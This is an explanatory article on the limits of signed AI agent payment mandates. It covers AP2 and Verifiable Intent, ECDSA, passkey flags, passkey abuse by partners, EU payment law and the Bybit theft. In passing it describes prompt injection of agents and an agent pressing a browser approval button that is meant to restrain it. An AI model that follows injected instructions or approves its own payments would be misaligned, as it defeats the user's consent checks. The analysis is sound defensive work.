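# What a valid signature on an AI agent mandate cannot establish

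## What a signed mandate is and what checking it shows

A mandate is a digitally signed statement of what a user allows an AI agent to do and within what limits. Technology and payment companies began publishing formats for mandates in 2025, as AI agents started to shop and pay on people's behalf. Until then, online payment had relied on a person pressing "buy" on a website they trusted. When an agent buys a laptop while its user sleeps, the user doesn't press "buy", so the shop and the bank need another reason to believe that the user approved the purchase. The signed mandate is meant to provide that reason.

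Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The core of AP2's current version is *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. Mastercard followed in March 2026 with *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a compatible format developed with Google that is still a draft. Both companies have since contributed their work to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The Alliance's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, describes the two as complementary, with AP2 standardising how people define and communicate consent and Verifiable Intent standardising the evidence of it.

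The relying agent is the AI agent that receives a mandate and must decide whether to act on it. Even if it checks the signature correctly, the check does not show whether the user wants the purchase.

### Keys, signatures and the word "valid"

A digital signature uses a pair of numbers called the private key and the public key. A device picks the private key at random and keeps it secret. It then computes the public key, which anyone may have, from the private key. This takes a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way to compute the private key from the public key.

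The sample mandates in AP2's *Payment Mandate* use a standard scheme called ECDSA, whose arithmetic is short enough to follow. Everyone shares a fixed point $G$ on a certain curve, along with a rule for adding points together. The private key is a number $d$, and the public key is the point $Q = dG$, which is $G$ added to itself $d$ times. To sign a mandate, the device first runs the mandate's bytes (its raw data) through a hash function. This condenses data of any length into a number of fixed length, and changing a single character gives a completely different result. Call that number $h$. The device then picks a fresh secret random number $k$, takes $r$ from the horizontal coordinate of the point $kG$, and computes

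$$s = \frac{h + rd}{k}$$

in arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed large number. The signature is the pair $(r, s)$. A verifier, who knows $Q$ but not $d$, computes the point

$$\frac{h}{s}\,G + \frac{r}{s}\,Q$$

and accepts the signature if the horizontal coordinate of this point matches $r$. For a genuine signature it will, because putting $dG$ in place of $Q$ turns the whole expression into $kG$, the point that $r$ came from. Without $d$, nobody knows a feasible way to produce a pair that passes.

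A signature is valid when this check succeeds. Validity rules out forgery by someone without the private key and any change to the terms after signing. But the check uses only the bytes, the signature and the public key, so it can't show who used the key, what was on their screen or what they were thinking. It can't show when they signed either, because the creation date in a mandate is another field that the signing software filled in. A valid signature therefore supports a key-level claim, that a given key signed given terms. The consent-level claim, that the user knowingly and freely agreed to those terms, needs further evidence.

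A public key doesn't identify its owner, so someone has to vouch for whose it is. In Verifiable Intent, a credential provider, such as a card issuer, signs a credential that contains the public key of the user's device and lasts about a year. AP2's *Agent Authorization* permits a similar arrangement and also a simpler one, in which the company that supplies the agent collects the user's approval on its own screen and signs with its own key, so the user doesn't need one. AP2's sample open mandates use the simpler arrangement, with a signing key labeled "agent-provider-key-1".

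### What a mandate contains

Suppose a user signs a mandate that allows an agent to buy a laptop for up to £600, at any of three named shops, within 14 days. On day 9 the agent finds one at £580. AP2 would split the permission into two linked mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The Payment Mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the firms that move the money. The agent can show each party only the fields that party needs and replace the rest with hashes.

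| Field | What it holds | In the laptop case |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | Currency, maximum and optional minimum | GBP, maximum 60000 (pence) |
| Allowed merchants and payees | The shops that may sell and receive payment | Three named shops |
| Line items | Acceptable product identifiers and a quantity | Identifiers of the permitted laptops, quantity 1 |
| Expiry | The moment the mandate lapses | 14 days after signing |
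| Agent key | Public key of the one agent that may use the mandate | The shopping agent's key |
| Reference | Hash of the matching open Checkout Mandate | Ties the money to the laptop |

Amounts are whole numbers of the smallest currency unit, so £600 is written as 60000. The schema in AP2's documentation specifies whole numbers, but one example beneath it gives a maximum of 100.50. The range applies to each payment. For repeated purchases under one mandate, AP2 has separate limits on frequency and total budget.

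Under the rules in AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, an item in the basket matches the line-items field only if its identifier, often a stock number, is on the list and the quantities match. A user may ask for "a decent laptop for college", but the shop's software cannot enforce those words. Someone has to turn them into identifiers before the user signs, or omit the field and rely on the price and shop limits alone. This normally falls to the agent, since under AP2 the agent drafts the mandate and the user approves it. Verifiable Intent makes a similar distinction. Mastercard lists amount, payee and merchant as limits that machines can enforce, and treats product name, brand, colour and size as descriptive context.

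Expiry is optional in AP2's schema, though the specification recommends that an open mandate last no longer than the task requires. A short validity period reduces the chance that the user has changed their mind by the time the agent uses the mandate.

An open mandate must include the agent's public key. Only an agent with the matching private key can then make a purchase under the mandate, so someone who steals the mandate alone can't spend under it. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests putting ordinary code between the language model and the private key to check each purchase before signing it. This precaution follows from the assumption in AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that an AI model reads. AP2 therefore treats every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker.

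Another hash ties the payment to the purchase. Once the agent has chosen, the shop writes out and signs the final basket. The hash of that signed basket goes into the final Checkout Mandate as `checkout_hash` and into the final Payment Mandate as `transaction_id`. If a thief attaches the payment to a different basket, or the shop changes the basket after approval, the hashes won't match. Verifiable Intent uses the same two fields for the same purpose.

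AP2 also has a field called `risk_data`, for risk signals that the approval screen's software collected when it created the mandate. It is the most obvious place for evidence about the circumstances of signing, but it is optional, and the schema does not specify what goes into it.

### Open and closed mandates

An open mandate sets limits, and the agent later chooses an exact action within them. A closed mandate covers one exact action, such as buying one basket at one price. The shop and the payment firms always end up with a closed mandate, but who signs it differs between the two kinds of journey.

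If the user is present at the purchase, they approve the finished basket and the closed mandate is signed directly. If the user will be absent, they approve only the limits, which are set out in an open mandate. The agent later fills in the details, signs a closed mandate with its own key, and presents the open and closed mandates together. In AP2's worked example, an agent provider's key signs an open mandate for a pair of gold trainers at up to 200 US dollars, valid for one hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent's key signs a payment of 199 dollars. The user approved only the open mandate, and no human key signed the payment.

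In the laptop case the interval is nine days. The agent will sign the £580 purchase, and the last act anyone could attribute to the user is signing the limits on day 0. That interval is normal for the format, since Mastercard makes an open approval valid for between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent's closing signature is valid for about five minutes.

Suppose a closed mandate, signed four minutes ago, sends £8,000 to a payee the user has never paid before. In this transfer case, the signed terms specify the exact amount and recipient, so the agent has nothing left to choose. Four minutes is well within the roughly 15 that Mastercard allows for a purchase the user has personally confirmed. The specifications don't fully cover this case yet, because AP2 initially supports payments that the merchant pulls, such as card payments, and has real-time bank transfers on its roadmap. But AP2 allows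 for new mandate types, and an amount, a payee and a source of funds apply to bank transfers too.

### The checks, in order

A verifier under AP2 must do its checking in deterministic code, never in a language model. The sequence runs roughly as follows.

1. Check the first signature in the chain against a key that the verifier already trusts, belonging to a credential issuer or an agent provider.
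2. Follow the chain. Each later signature must be valid under the key named in the link before it, and a closed mandate must contain the hash of its open one, so that nobody can pair a purchase with a different permission.
3. Recompute the hash of every revealed field and match it against the hashes in the signed text.
4. Reject anything that has expired.
5. Confirm that every value already fixed in the open mandate reappears unchanged in the closed one.
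6. Test the closed mandate against each limit. A limit of a type that the verifier does not recognise counts as a failure.
7. Recompute the hash of the basket and compare it with the one in the mandate.
8. Look for reuse. The agent may not present a second purchase under the same open mandate unless it has a receipt rejecting the previous one.

The laptop purchase passes because the price, 58000 pence, is under the 60000 limit, the shop and the product identifier are on the allowed lists, and day 9 falls within the 14 days. The transfer passes more quickly because a closed mandate that the user approved directly has no limits to test. The relying agent would do either one for a willing user without hesitation.

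All these steps compare parts of the mandate with one another, with a key, with a clock or with the order itself. An individual draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, makes a related criticism of Verifiable Intent. According to the draft, Verifiable Intent's limits on merchants, items, payees, amounts, budgets and recurrence are enough to authorise an action, but they do not bind that action to the state of the world, which includes the user, when the agent carries it out.

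### From a key to a person

A valid signature shows the relying agent that "this key signed these bytes". Six further premises must hold before the agent can conclude that "this person wants this done now".

1. The user made the signature, and no other person or program with access to the key did.
2. The user saw the terms that the key signed.
3. The user understood those terms, including, for an open mandate, the range of actions they permit.
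4. Nobody deceived the user about the facts behind the decision, such as who the payee is.
5. Nobody coerced the user.
6. The user has not changed their mind.

The consent-level claim is true if the user saw the terms, understood them, and signed without being deceived or coerced. But it covers only the moment of signing. Showing that the user still consents when the agent acts also requires the premise that the user has not changed their mind.

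Each premise marks a gap, something that must be true for the user to want the action but that the signature does not show. In the transfer case, a relative who knows the phone's passcode may have approved the £8,000. The phone may have displayed a different payee. The user may have mistaken the request for a login prompt. A caller posing as the bank may have persuaded the user that the money was going somewhere safe, or someone may have been standing over the user at the time. The user may also have properly approved the payment four minutes ago and since had second thoughts. Any of these cases can produce the same bytes and the same valid signature as an ordinary payment to a builder. The check is a fixed calculation on those inputs, so it returns the same answer every time, and rerunning it or using a stronger algorithm would not help the agent tell these cases apart.

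A valid signature is still useful because it lets the agent rule out forgery by anyone without access to the key and changes to the terms in transit. Most of the problems it can't rule out are human ones.

### Proof about a key and proof about intent

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of non-repudiation, the property that stops a party from credibly denying that it authorised something. Key-holder non-repudiation proves that the holder of a private key produced a signature, and they regard it as reliably achievable. Intent non-repudiation would also prove that a human understood and intended the specific effect. They class that as an open problem that more cryptography cannot solve.

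The protocols' own language is stronger. The AP2 overview bases trust on "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent from the user". UCP, a companion standard for online shops, describes mandates in its *AP2 Mandates Extension* as proving that "the user explicitly authorized the specific checkout state and funds transfer". Writing for Mastercard, Fourez (2026) promises "cryptographic proof of authorization" in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, and Kaushik writes of verifiable evidence of "what the user actually approved". Under the distinction that Surapani and colleagues draw, these phrases present key-holder proof as proof of intent.

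The wording can be fairly defended. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses the phrase about proof of intent in response to the worry that an agent will misread a request or invent product details and buy the wrong thing. Limits the user has signed are a real advance against that risk, because they cap the damage however badly the model reasons. The technical text is also more carefully worded than the slogans. Mastercard defines its format as evidence that an agent's actions "were within the scope delegated by a human user", which is a statement about the agent. In AP2, the verifier *trusts* a credential issuer or an agent provider to ensure that a mandate is created only after appropriate consent. AP2 therefore assumes that the trusted surface (the screen and software that show the user the terms and collect the signature) obtained that consent, and the signature can verify whether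 or not it did.

Surapani and colleagues' explanation of the intent gap fits the laptop purchase better than the transfer. In their account, a human approves a broad task and a language model reasons its way to a specific action, but that reasoning leaves no cryptographic record. They see two ways to bridge the gap, bringing the human back in for consequential actions or formally proving that the action falls within the original instruction. Checking the laptop's £580 price against the £600 limit is a small formal proof of this kind, but it cannot show that this is the laptop the user had in mind. The transfer has no agent reasoning to bridge, since its terms name the exact amount and payee. A formal proof of scope would succeed trivially, but the £8,000 could still be going to a fraudster.

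## Whether the user made the signature

The £8,000 transfer is the user's own act only if the user made the signature. Phones and computers sign for anyone who can unlock them, and sometimes for unauthorised software.

### Copying a key and borrowing it

An attacker can get a valid signature by copying the private key and signing anywhere, or by making the device that holds the key produce the signature.

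A key stored in an ordinary file is easy to copy. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) uses this attack and four other incidents to argue that AI agents need better-protected keys.

A secure chip, which creates the key and signs without ever releasing it, blocks this kind of theft. Getting a key out of such a chip usually takes a physical attack. To an outsider, the ECDSA formula $s = (h + rd)/k$ has two unknowns, the private key $d$ and the one-off random number $k$. Anyone who learns $k$ for a single signature can rearrange the formula to

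$$d = \frac{sk - h}{r}$$

and keep the private key for good. In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab did this to a YubiKey 5, a popular security key, by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions as it signed. He needed the YubiKey itself and laboratory equipment, so few shoppers need to worry about this attack.

Using the key without the user's consent is much easier than stealing it. Malware running under the user's account can't read the key out of the chip, but it can send the chip a hash and request a signature. Ganesan points out that most desktop operating systems cannot attest which program made such a request. If the chip requires a touch or a fingerprint, the malware has to wait until the user expects to give one for another purpose, which amounts to showing the user false terms.

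A thief can use the key too. Anyone holding an unlocked phone can do whatever doesn't require a second check, and a thief who also knows the passcode can pass many of those checks. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported on thieves in American bars who watched people type their passcodes before stealing their iPhones. Apple responded in January 2024 with Stolen Device Protection. When the phone is away from familiar places, this setting requires a face or fingerprint, with no passcode fallback, to use saved passwords and passkeys. It also adds an hour's delay before anyone can enrol a new face or fingerprint. By default, it relaxes these rules at home, so it does little against someone who lives with the user.

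### What a passkey reports

A signing device may well use a passkey to sign a mandate. A passkey is a key pair for one website or service, kept by the user's phone, computer, password manager or security key. At an ordinary login, the website sends a random number called a challenge, and the device signs it. In Ganesan's design, the user signs a mandate the same way, with the mandate's hash as the challenge, so existing devices need no changes.

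The device signs the challenge together with its own short report, which includes two flags. "User present" means that somebody made a gesture, such as touching a sensor. "User verified" means that the device also checked and accepted a PIN, fingerprint or face. Because the signature covers the flags, changing them afterwards would invalidate it.

Anyone who can reach the device can supply the gesture. *A Framework for Abusability Analysis* (Daffalla, Bhattacharya and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) gives the example of an office worker who leaves a computer unlocked with a security key plugged in. A coworker opens the login page for the worker's Yahoo Mail, taps the key and gets in. Verification by PIN or fingerprint would have stopped that coworker, but not someone who knew the PIN or had a finger enrolled on the device. The device doesn't send the fingerprint to the service or indicate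 which finger matched. The World Wide Web Consortium's passkey standard, WebAuthn, states that verification doesn't identify a particular person, and that the "same user" may be several people sharing a device.

Two further flags show whether the passkey can sync to other devices and whether it is backed up. A verifier can use them to distinguish a synced passkey from one confined to a single device, the kind Ganesan recommends for approving mandates.

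Hardware attestation adds evidence about the device. When the device creates a key, it can sign a statement about that key using another key that the manufacturer vouches for. A verifier can then confirm that the new key is stored in a certain type of chip and can't leave it. On Android, the statement can also cover whether the phone started up with unmodified system software. This evidence makes a copied key very unlikely and rules out some malware. But the statement describes the device when it created the key, and contains nothing about whose fingerprints the device accepts, who knows the PIN or who is holding the phone now. Synced passkeys generally lack attestation because copies may exist on several devices.

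App developers can tie a signature a little more closely to a particular finger. On iPhones and Android phones, an app can create a key that stops working as soon as anyone enrols a new fingerprint or face. Passkeys lack this protection. Daffalla and colleagues explain that the FIDO2 standards behind passkeys don't support tying a passkey to one person's biometric, and that doing so might make passkeys harder to use.

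### Passkeys in abusive relationships

Daffalla and colleagues studied partners, relatives and coworkers who can pick up the victim's phone and who know the PIN or can make the victim disclose it. Security engineers usually picture a remote attacker who has never touched the phone. The researchers examined 19 services that accept passkeys and identified seven kinds of abuse, each of which worked on at least one service.

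In one set of tests, researchers added an attacker's fingerprint to a Mac, a Windows computer and an Android phone, then tried to log in to ten services from each. All 30 attempts succeeded. Adding the fingerprint required only the device's PIN or password, and none of the three systems notified the owner. The Mac and the Android phone listed fingerprints under names like "Finger 1" and "Finger 2", while Windows 10 did not list them. An added fingerprint still works after the owner changes the password.

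The researchers also copied passkeys to a second device. On Apple's systems, they could send a passkey by AirDrop, put it in a shared password group, or sign in to the victim's iCloud account and keep a copy of the stored passkeys when signing out. The copies worked on all twelve services they were able to test. Deleting the passkey from the victim's own phone did not disable a copy sent by AirDrop or kept from iCloud. The victim has to revoke the passkey at the service, and the researchers found no way to do that on TikTok.

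An abuser can also register their own passkey on the victim's account. Ten of the twelve services allowed this after a single login, and six of those ten required no further check. The other two, TikTok and Twitter, blocked it only because they allow one passkey per account.

These tests show what an abuser could do in 2024, when the research began, but not how many people do it. The researchers played both victim and abuser on test accounts, and they tested logins rather than mandates. But if a passkey signs mandates, anyone who can use it to log in can probably use it to approve a payment too. The resulting mandate would carry the "user verified" flag. If the abuser had added a fingerprint to the victim's phone, the mandate would also come from that phone, so the attestation would be valid.

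Victims often can't tell that an attacker has added a passkey to their account. In *Maybe there's only one passkey?* (Daffalla, Myers and colleagues, 2026), 31 people investigated a staged break-in of this kind on a Google, PayPal or LinkedIn account. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and seven were consultants at a clinic that helps victims of technology abuse. Many didn't find the attacker's passkey until a researcher nudged them. Nobody managed to remove it, change the password and end the attacker's sessions without help. Some ran Google's Security Checkup, which doesn't cover passkeys, and thought they were done. The relying agent therefore can't infer much from a user never having reported a problem with a key.

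### Keys registered by an impostor

Someone who registers their own key in the user's name can sign as the user without access to the user's devices. Under Verifiable Intent, an impostor who got through the card issuer's enrolment check could sign mandates that pass verification for as long as the credential lasted.

Criminals already do something similar with phone wallets. In February 2025, the security journalist Brian Krebs described how phishing groups collect card details through fake delivery and road-toll messages. They then trick the victim into handing over the one-time code the bank sends to link the card to a wallet, and add the card to an Apple or Google wallet on a phone they own. Attestation doesn't prevent this, because the criminals' phone is genuine.

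### When an agent or its provider can sign

AP2 requires the trusted surface to be "non-agentic", meaning that it runs only ordinary code, with no language model. That rule governs how a company builds the approval screen, but it can't stop an agent that controls the user's mouse and keyboard from pressing an approval button in a browser window on the same computer. A fingerprint check, or moving the approval to a phone that the agent can't operate, would prevent this. AP2 also allows one company to play every role in a transaction, in which case the company that supplies the agent also runs the screen that is supposed to restrain it.

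The key may also belong to a company on a list of trusted agent providers. AP2 allows this even when the user is present and approving an exact basket. A valid signature then shows only that the provider's system recorded an approval. That approval could have come from anyone using the logged-in account, including an impostor with a stolen password or a relative on a shared family tablet. AP2's documentation describes a closed mandate as capturing "the user's (or agent's) authorization", and the relying agent needs to determine which of the two it has.

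In Ganesan's design, a separate program that the agent cannot access holds the agent's keys and checks the mandate before each signature. For risky actions, it sends a summary of the exact action to the person's phone, and the person uses a passkey to sign that action alone. Each of the agent's signatures carries one flag showing that the action is within the mandate and another showing whether a human approved it specifically.

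The design also grades how well the agent's keys are protected:

| Assurance level | Where the agent's key is |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Ordinary software |
| AL1 | The operating system's key store, without separate hardware, or a cloud service's own identity system |
| AL2 | A dedicated security chip |
| AL3 | Protected hardware that isolates the agent's code as well as its key |

A shop would learn a good deal about the agent from these levels, but nothing about the user's passkey, which has no level. An agent at AL3 could be acting on a mandate that a flatmate approved with an added fingerprint. Ganesan also excludes several attackers from the analysis: anyone with administrator or kernel (deepest system-level) control of the machine, anyone who physically attacks the secure hardware, a compromised identity provider, and a human who knowingly approves something harmful. Excluding a compromised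 identity provider matters most for the relying agent, because an impostor can be registered through one. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, so the security claims rest on informal argument.

AP2's published list of threats is narrower, covering mandates that an attacker steals or mismatches, payments altered in transit, theft of payment credentials, agents lured into bad purchases, and double spending. It doesn't mention malware on the signing device, a stolen phone, an added fingerprint, a synced key or an impostor's registration. One entry concerns payments "not approved by the Trusted Surface", which equates approval on the screen with approval by the user. A payment protocol can reasonably leave these problems to phone makers and card issuers, but an agent relying on the signature is still exposed to any they miss.

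### Non-repudiation and the burden of proof

AP2's specification claims that mandates and receipts together provide "a non-repudiable picture of the transaction" if there is a dispute. Lawyers and cryptographers were already arguing over the word "non-repudiable" in 2000. That year, in *Ten Risks of PKI*, Carl Ellison and Bruce Schneier asked who is using a person's key. They pointed out that most people keep their keys on ordinary computers, where a virus or anyone at the keyboard can use them. They objected to laws in Utah and Washington that could hold the owner of a certified key responsible for whatever it signed. When a customer disputed a credit card order made by telephone, by contrast, the merchant had to prove that the customer had made it.

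Adrian McCullagh and William Caelli, in *Non-Repudiation in the Digital Environment* (2000), compared engineers' use of "non-repudiation" with the law on handwritten signatures. A person can always deny a handwritten signature by claiming that it was forged or that someone obtained it by fraud or improper pressure. If the person alleges forgery, whoever relies on the signature has to prove that it is genuine. Under the engineers' definition, the supposed signer has to prove instead that their own computer was at fault. McCullagh and Caelli argued that without trustworthy computers neither side could produce the evidence it needed.

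The engineers' position has some merit. If users could cancel any payment by blaming a virus, no shop would ship a laptop on the strength of a signature, and the key's owner is usually the person best placed to protect it. Their case is also stronger now than in 2000, because a key held in an attested chip behind a fingerprint check is much harder to misuse remotely, although a spouse whose fingerprint is also enrolled can still use it as easily as before.

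Under Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank whose customer denies authorising a payment must prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical fault. Even then, the recorded use of a payment instrument does not necessarily prove by itself that the customer authorised the payment. A court can still find the records convincing in a particular case, but the bank can't treat them as conclusive. Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 contain the same rule, so it would apply to the £8,000 if the user banks there.

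Correct login details may not show that the account holder made a payment. *Payment services* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) summarises the court's judgment of 15 October in the case of a woman in Poland who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, took the login details she entered and moved about €700 out of her account. The bank refused to refund her, saying she had been grossly negligent. The court held that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the national authority. After refunding the payment, the bank may seek the money back from the customer, but it must prove gross negligence.

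The directive's successor, the Payment Services Regulation, is nearly law. The European Commission's 2023 proposal kept the rule on evidence in Article 55. According to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026), the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on 1 December, and the Parliament has listed a final vote for 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so it can't apply before autumn 2028. Until then, Article 72 of the directive applies.

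The EU's rules on electronic signatures, known as eIDAS, don't presume that the named person made the signature. This is true even of a qualified signature, the highest grade, which requires a certificate from a supervised provider, a certified signing device, and a key that the signer can keep under their sole control with a high level of confidence. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, but people can dispute handwritten signatures too. National laws fill this gap differently. Italian law presumes that the holder used the signing device unless the holder proves otherwise. In Germany, a qualified signature counts as genuine on its face until someone shows facts that raise serious doubt.

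An ordinary passkey signature on a mandate isn't qualified, because no supervised provider has issued a qualified certificate for the key, so it gets none of these advantages. An agent provider's signature is closer to what eIDAS calls a seal, the corporate counterpart of a signature. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the data came from the company, but no presumption that it came from the company's customer.

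### Signs for and against

The relying agent can read some of the relevant evidence from the mandate and the credential behind it. The card issuer, the bank or the agent provider usually holds the rest, such as recent changes to the account. AP2's optional `risk_data` field could carry that evidence.

| What to look at | Raises confidence | Lowers confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whose key signed | The user's own | An agent provider's, with only an account login behind it |
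| Passkey flags | User verified | User present only |
| Where the key is | One device, with attestation | Synced or shared, or no attestation |
| Registration | Months old, after a strong identity check | Recent, or soon after a password reset or a change of phone number |
| Where the approval happened | A device the agent can't operate | The same computer the agent controls |
| Recent changes | None on record | A new fingerprint, passkey or device on the account |
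| Reports | None | A lost phone or a suspected break-in |

A recent key registration deserves the most weight when the suspect is a distant attacker, since an impostor has good reason to spend the money before the victim notices. But the user may just have bought a new phone. For the laptop, the delivery address helps to distinguish these cases. A stranger gains little from an order sent to the user's usual address. A new key combined with a new address is a bad sign.

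None of this works well against someone in the same home. A partner whose fingerprint has been added to the phone can produce a verified signature from an attested device that the user registered long ago, and the laptop would arrive at the right address. The agent has to look instead for an out-of-character request or signs that other people use the phone. If the £8,000 transfer raises such a doubt, asking for confirmation on the same phone may only reach the person who signed the first time. The agent should use an independent channel that the other person is unlikely to control, such as a call to the user's workplace on a number that was on file before the doubt arose.

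## Whether the user was shown what the signature covers

Suppose the user did approve the £8,000 transfer themselves, on their own phone. The phone may still have signed a different payee or amount from the one they read on the screen.

### How the screen and the signature come apart

If a passkey signs a mandate the way it signs a login, the challenge is the mandate's hash, and the browser adds the website's address. The phone doesn't display the hash, which is 32 bytes that nobody could read anyway. The phone's own prompt typically names the website and asks for a fingerprint. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, point out that the user therefore sees whatever the page shows.

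A web page can show £8,000 going to a builder while submitting the hash of a mandate that pays someone else. The user touches the sensor, the phone signs, and the mandate passes every check. Malware that signs without the user has to bypass the fingerprint check, but a false display gets the user to provide the fingerprint. Signing the website's address stops a copycat site from collecting a signature that works on the real one, but it doesn't help if the real site's page is wrong.

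WebAuthn's first edition, in 2019, had an optional extension for showing transaction text on the device that signs. Browsers didn't adopt it, and the second edition dropped it. A later specification from the same consortium, Secure Payment Confirmation, makes the browser display the payee and amount and adds both to the data that the passkey signs. An attacker who has altered a shop's web page would also have to alter the browser to show the user a false payee or amount. This suits the transfer, which has few other terms. An open mandate also has a product list, a set of permitted shops and an expiry date, and the user would still depend on the page to show those.

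### From WYSIWYS to the trusted surface

Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen named the requirement "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) in 1998. *What is WYSIWYS?*, a short guide from their company, Cryptomathic, describes it as the ability to demonstrate that the text on the user's screen is authentic and that the user can sign only if nobody has tampered with it.

The requirement cannot be met literally because, as Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues argue in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, signers never see the bits they sign, only one possible representation of them. A mandate for £8,000 contains the number 800000 and the code GBP, which a program has to turn into "£8,000.00". If the program fails to divide by 100, or cuts off a long payee name, the user sees the wrong amount or an incomplete name. One response was to hold the representation fixed as well as the data.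 In *What You See Is What You Sign*, Scheibelhofer proposed a trustworthy viewer for structured documents that used signed stylesheets, which specify how a document is laid out.

The European Commission's 2018 technical standards for payments require providers to show the payer the amount and the payee while the payer authenticates a remote payment. The authentication code must be linked to both, so that changing either invalidates it.

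AP2 makes the trusted surface responsible for showing the user what the signature covers. It bans language models from the surface, which prevents a model from paraphrasing the terms wrongly at the last moment. The display can still be wrong, for example if someone alters the surface's code to show false terms. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv et al., 2026), a security analysis of AP2, assumes that no language model drives the surface but treats faithful display as a requirement that a deployment can fail.

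### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to the North Korean state. Bybit kept the cryptocurrency in a "cold" wallet, a reserve separate from the wallet it used for daily business, and at least three authorised people had to sign each transaction. They signed through a web page run by a supplier, Safe{Wallet}.

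The attackers started with the supplier, Safe. On 4 February one of its developers downloaded a malicious software project onto a work laptop, according to findings by Safe and the security firm Mandiant reported in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The attackers then hijacked the developer's logged-in sessions with Amazon's cloud service, which got them past multi-factor authentication. Sygnia, which Bybit hired to investigate, found that they had planted malicious code in the cloud storage behind Safe's web page. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports that the code disappeared from there two minutes after the theft. Anyone inspecting the page later that day would have found nothing wrong, but the investigators recovered a copy of the code from a browser's cache.

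*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) uses the altered code to reconstruct what happened at each signature. For most customers the page behaved normally. When one of Bybit's signers approved a transfer from the cold wallet, the code set the intended transaction aside and sent a different one to the signer's hardware wallet, the small device that holds the key. That transaction handed control of the cold wallet to the attackers. Once the device had signed it, the code put the original transaction back on the page, so the next signer probably saw the ordinary transfer too.

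The hardware wallets had their own screens, which the altered page didn't control. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* summarises his account, given in a livestream about two hours after the theft. He said the web address was genuine, the page looked correct, and he hadn't checked the details on his device before signing.

Even if the signer had read every character his hardware wallet displayed, he might still have approved the Bybit transaction. Some wallets can't display this kind of message, so the user has to sign without seeing it. Rivas and colleagues show that a more capable device would have displayed a recipient address, a long string of encoded data and an operation type of 1, where Bybit's usual transfers had 0. Bybit had also made a legitimate type 1 transaction that January.

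All the signatures were valid. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) said that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's contracts or source code, and Bybit announced that two forensic firms had found no break-in on its own systems. Requiring three signers guards against one who is careless or corrupt, but these three relied on the same page, so one altered script misled them all. The page used ordinary code to display transactions, so AP2's ban on language models in the trusted surface would not have prevented the theft.

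A display is more convincing when a second, independent display matches it. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends recomputing the transaction's hash on a separate secure computer and comparing it, byte by byte, with the hash on the hardware wallet. That is reasonable for an exchange moving large sums, but few people will compare 64 characters to buy a laptop. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet contract that allows only plain transfers, so that a device can show any transaction in readable words. Mandates already have this advantage, because a payee, an amount and an expiry date are much easier to display truthfully than arbitrary code.

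### Why the key-level proof survives a false display

Kodathala and colleagues built a system called Agent Step-Up (ASU) to work out what an approval proves. A gateway that the agent can't reach turns each proposed action into a structured record $\Delta$, with fields such as the payee and the amount, and computes its hash $h$. It builds an approval card from $\Delta$ and shows it on the user's phone. The passkey then signs the challenge

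$$c = H(\text{tag},\ h,\ id,\ n,\ g)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, the tag is a fixed label, $id$ identifies the approval, $n$ is a fresh random number, and $g$ is the hash of any standing permission the user grants at the same time. The gateway carries out the stored $\Delta$, whatever the agent sends later.

Their claims about this system rest on three hypotheses.

- **H1:** The user decides from the trusted part of the card and ignores any explanation the agent has written.
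- **H2:** Only the person who holds the device can register the user's first passkey.
- **H3:** The page that requests the signature is honest, so the card it shows matches the challenge it submits.

The key-level result is that anyone with the user's public key can verify that the user's device signed $h$ for that approval. Nobody can forge the signature, so the device must have signed $c$. Nobody can find two sets of inputs with the same hash, so $c$ corresponds to one $h$, and $h$ to one $\Delta$. The argument needs only H2, to ensure that the key is the user's. It doesn't depend on the screen, so it holds even if the display is false.

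To establish the consent-level result, that the user approved $\Delta$, we must also get from "the device signed $c$" to "the user saw and accepted $\Delta$", and that step depends on H1 and H3. Suppose a dishonest page shows the card for $\Delta_1$, a payment to the builder, but submits the challenge for $\Delta_2$, a payment to a thief. A judge who checks the signature will correctly conclude that the device signed $\Delta_2$, but would be wrong to conclude that the user approved $\Delta_2$.

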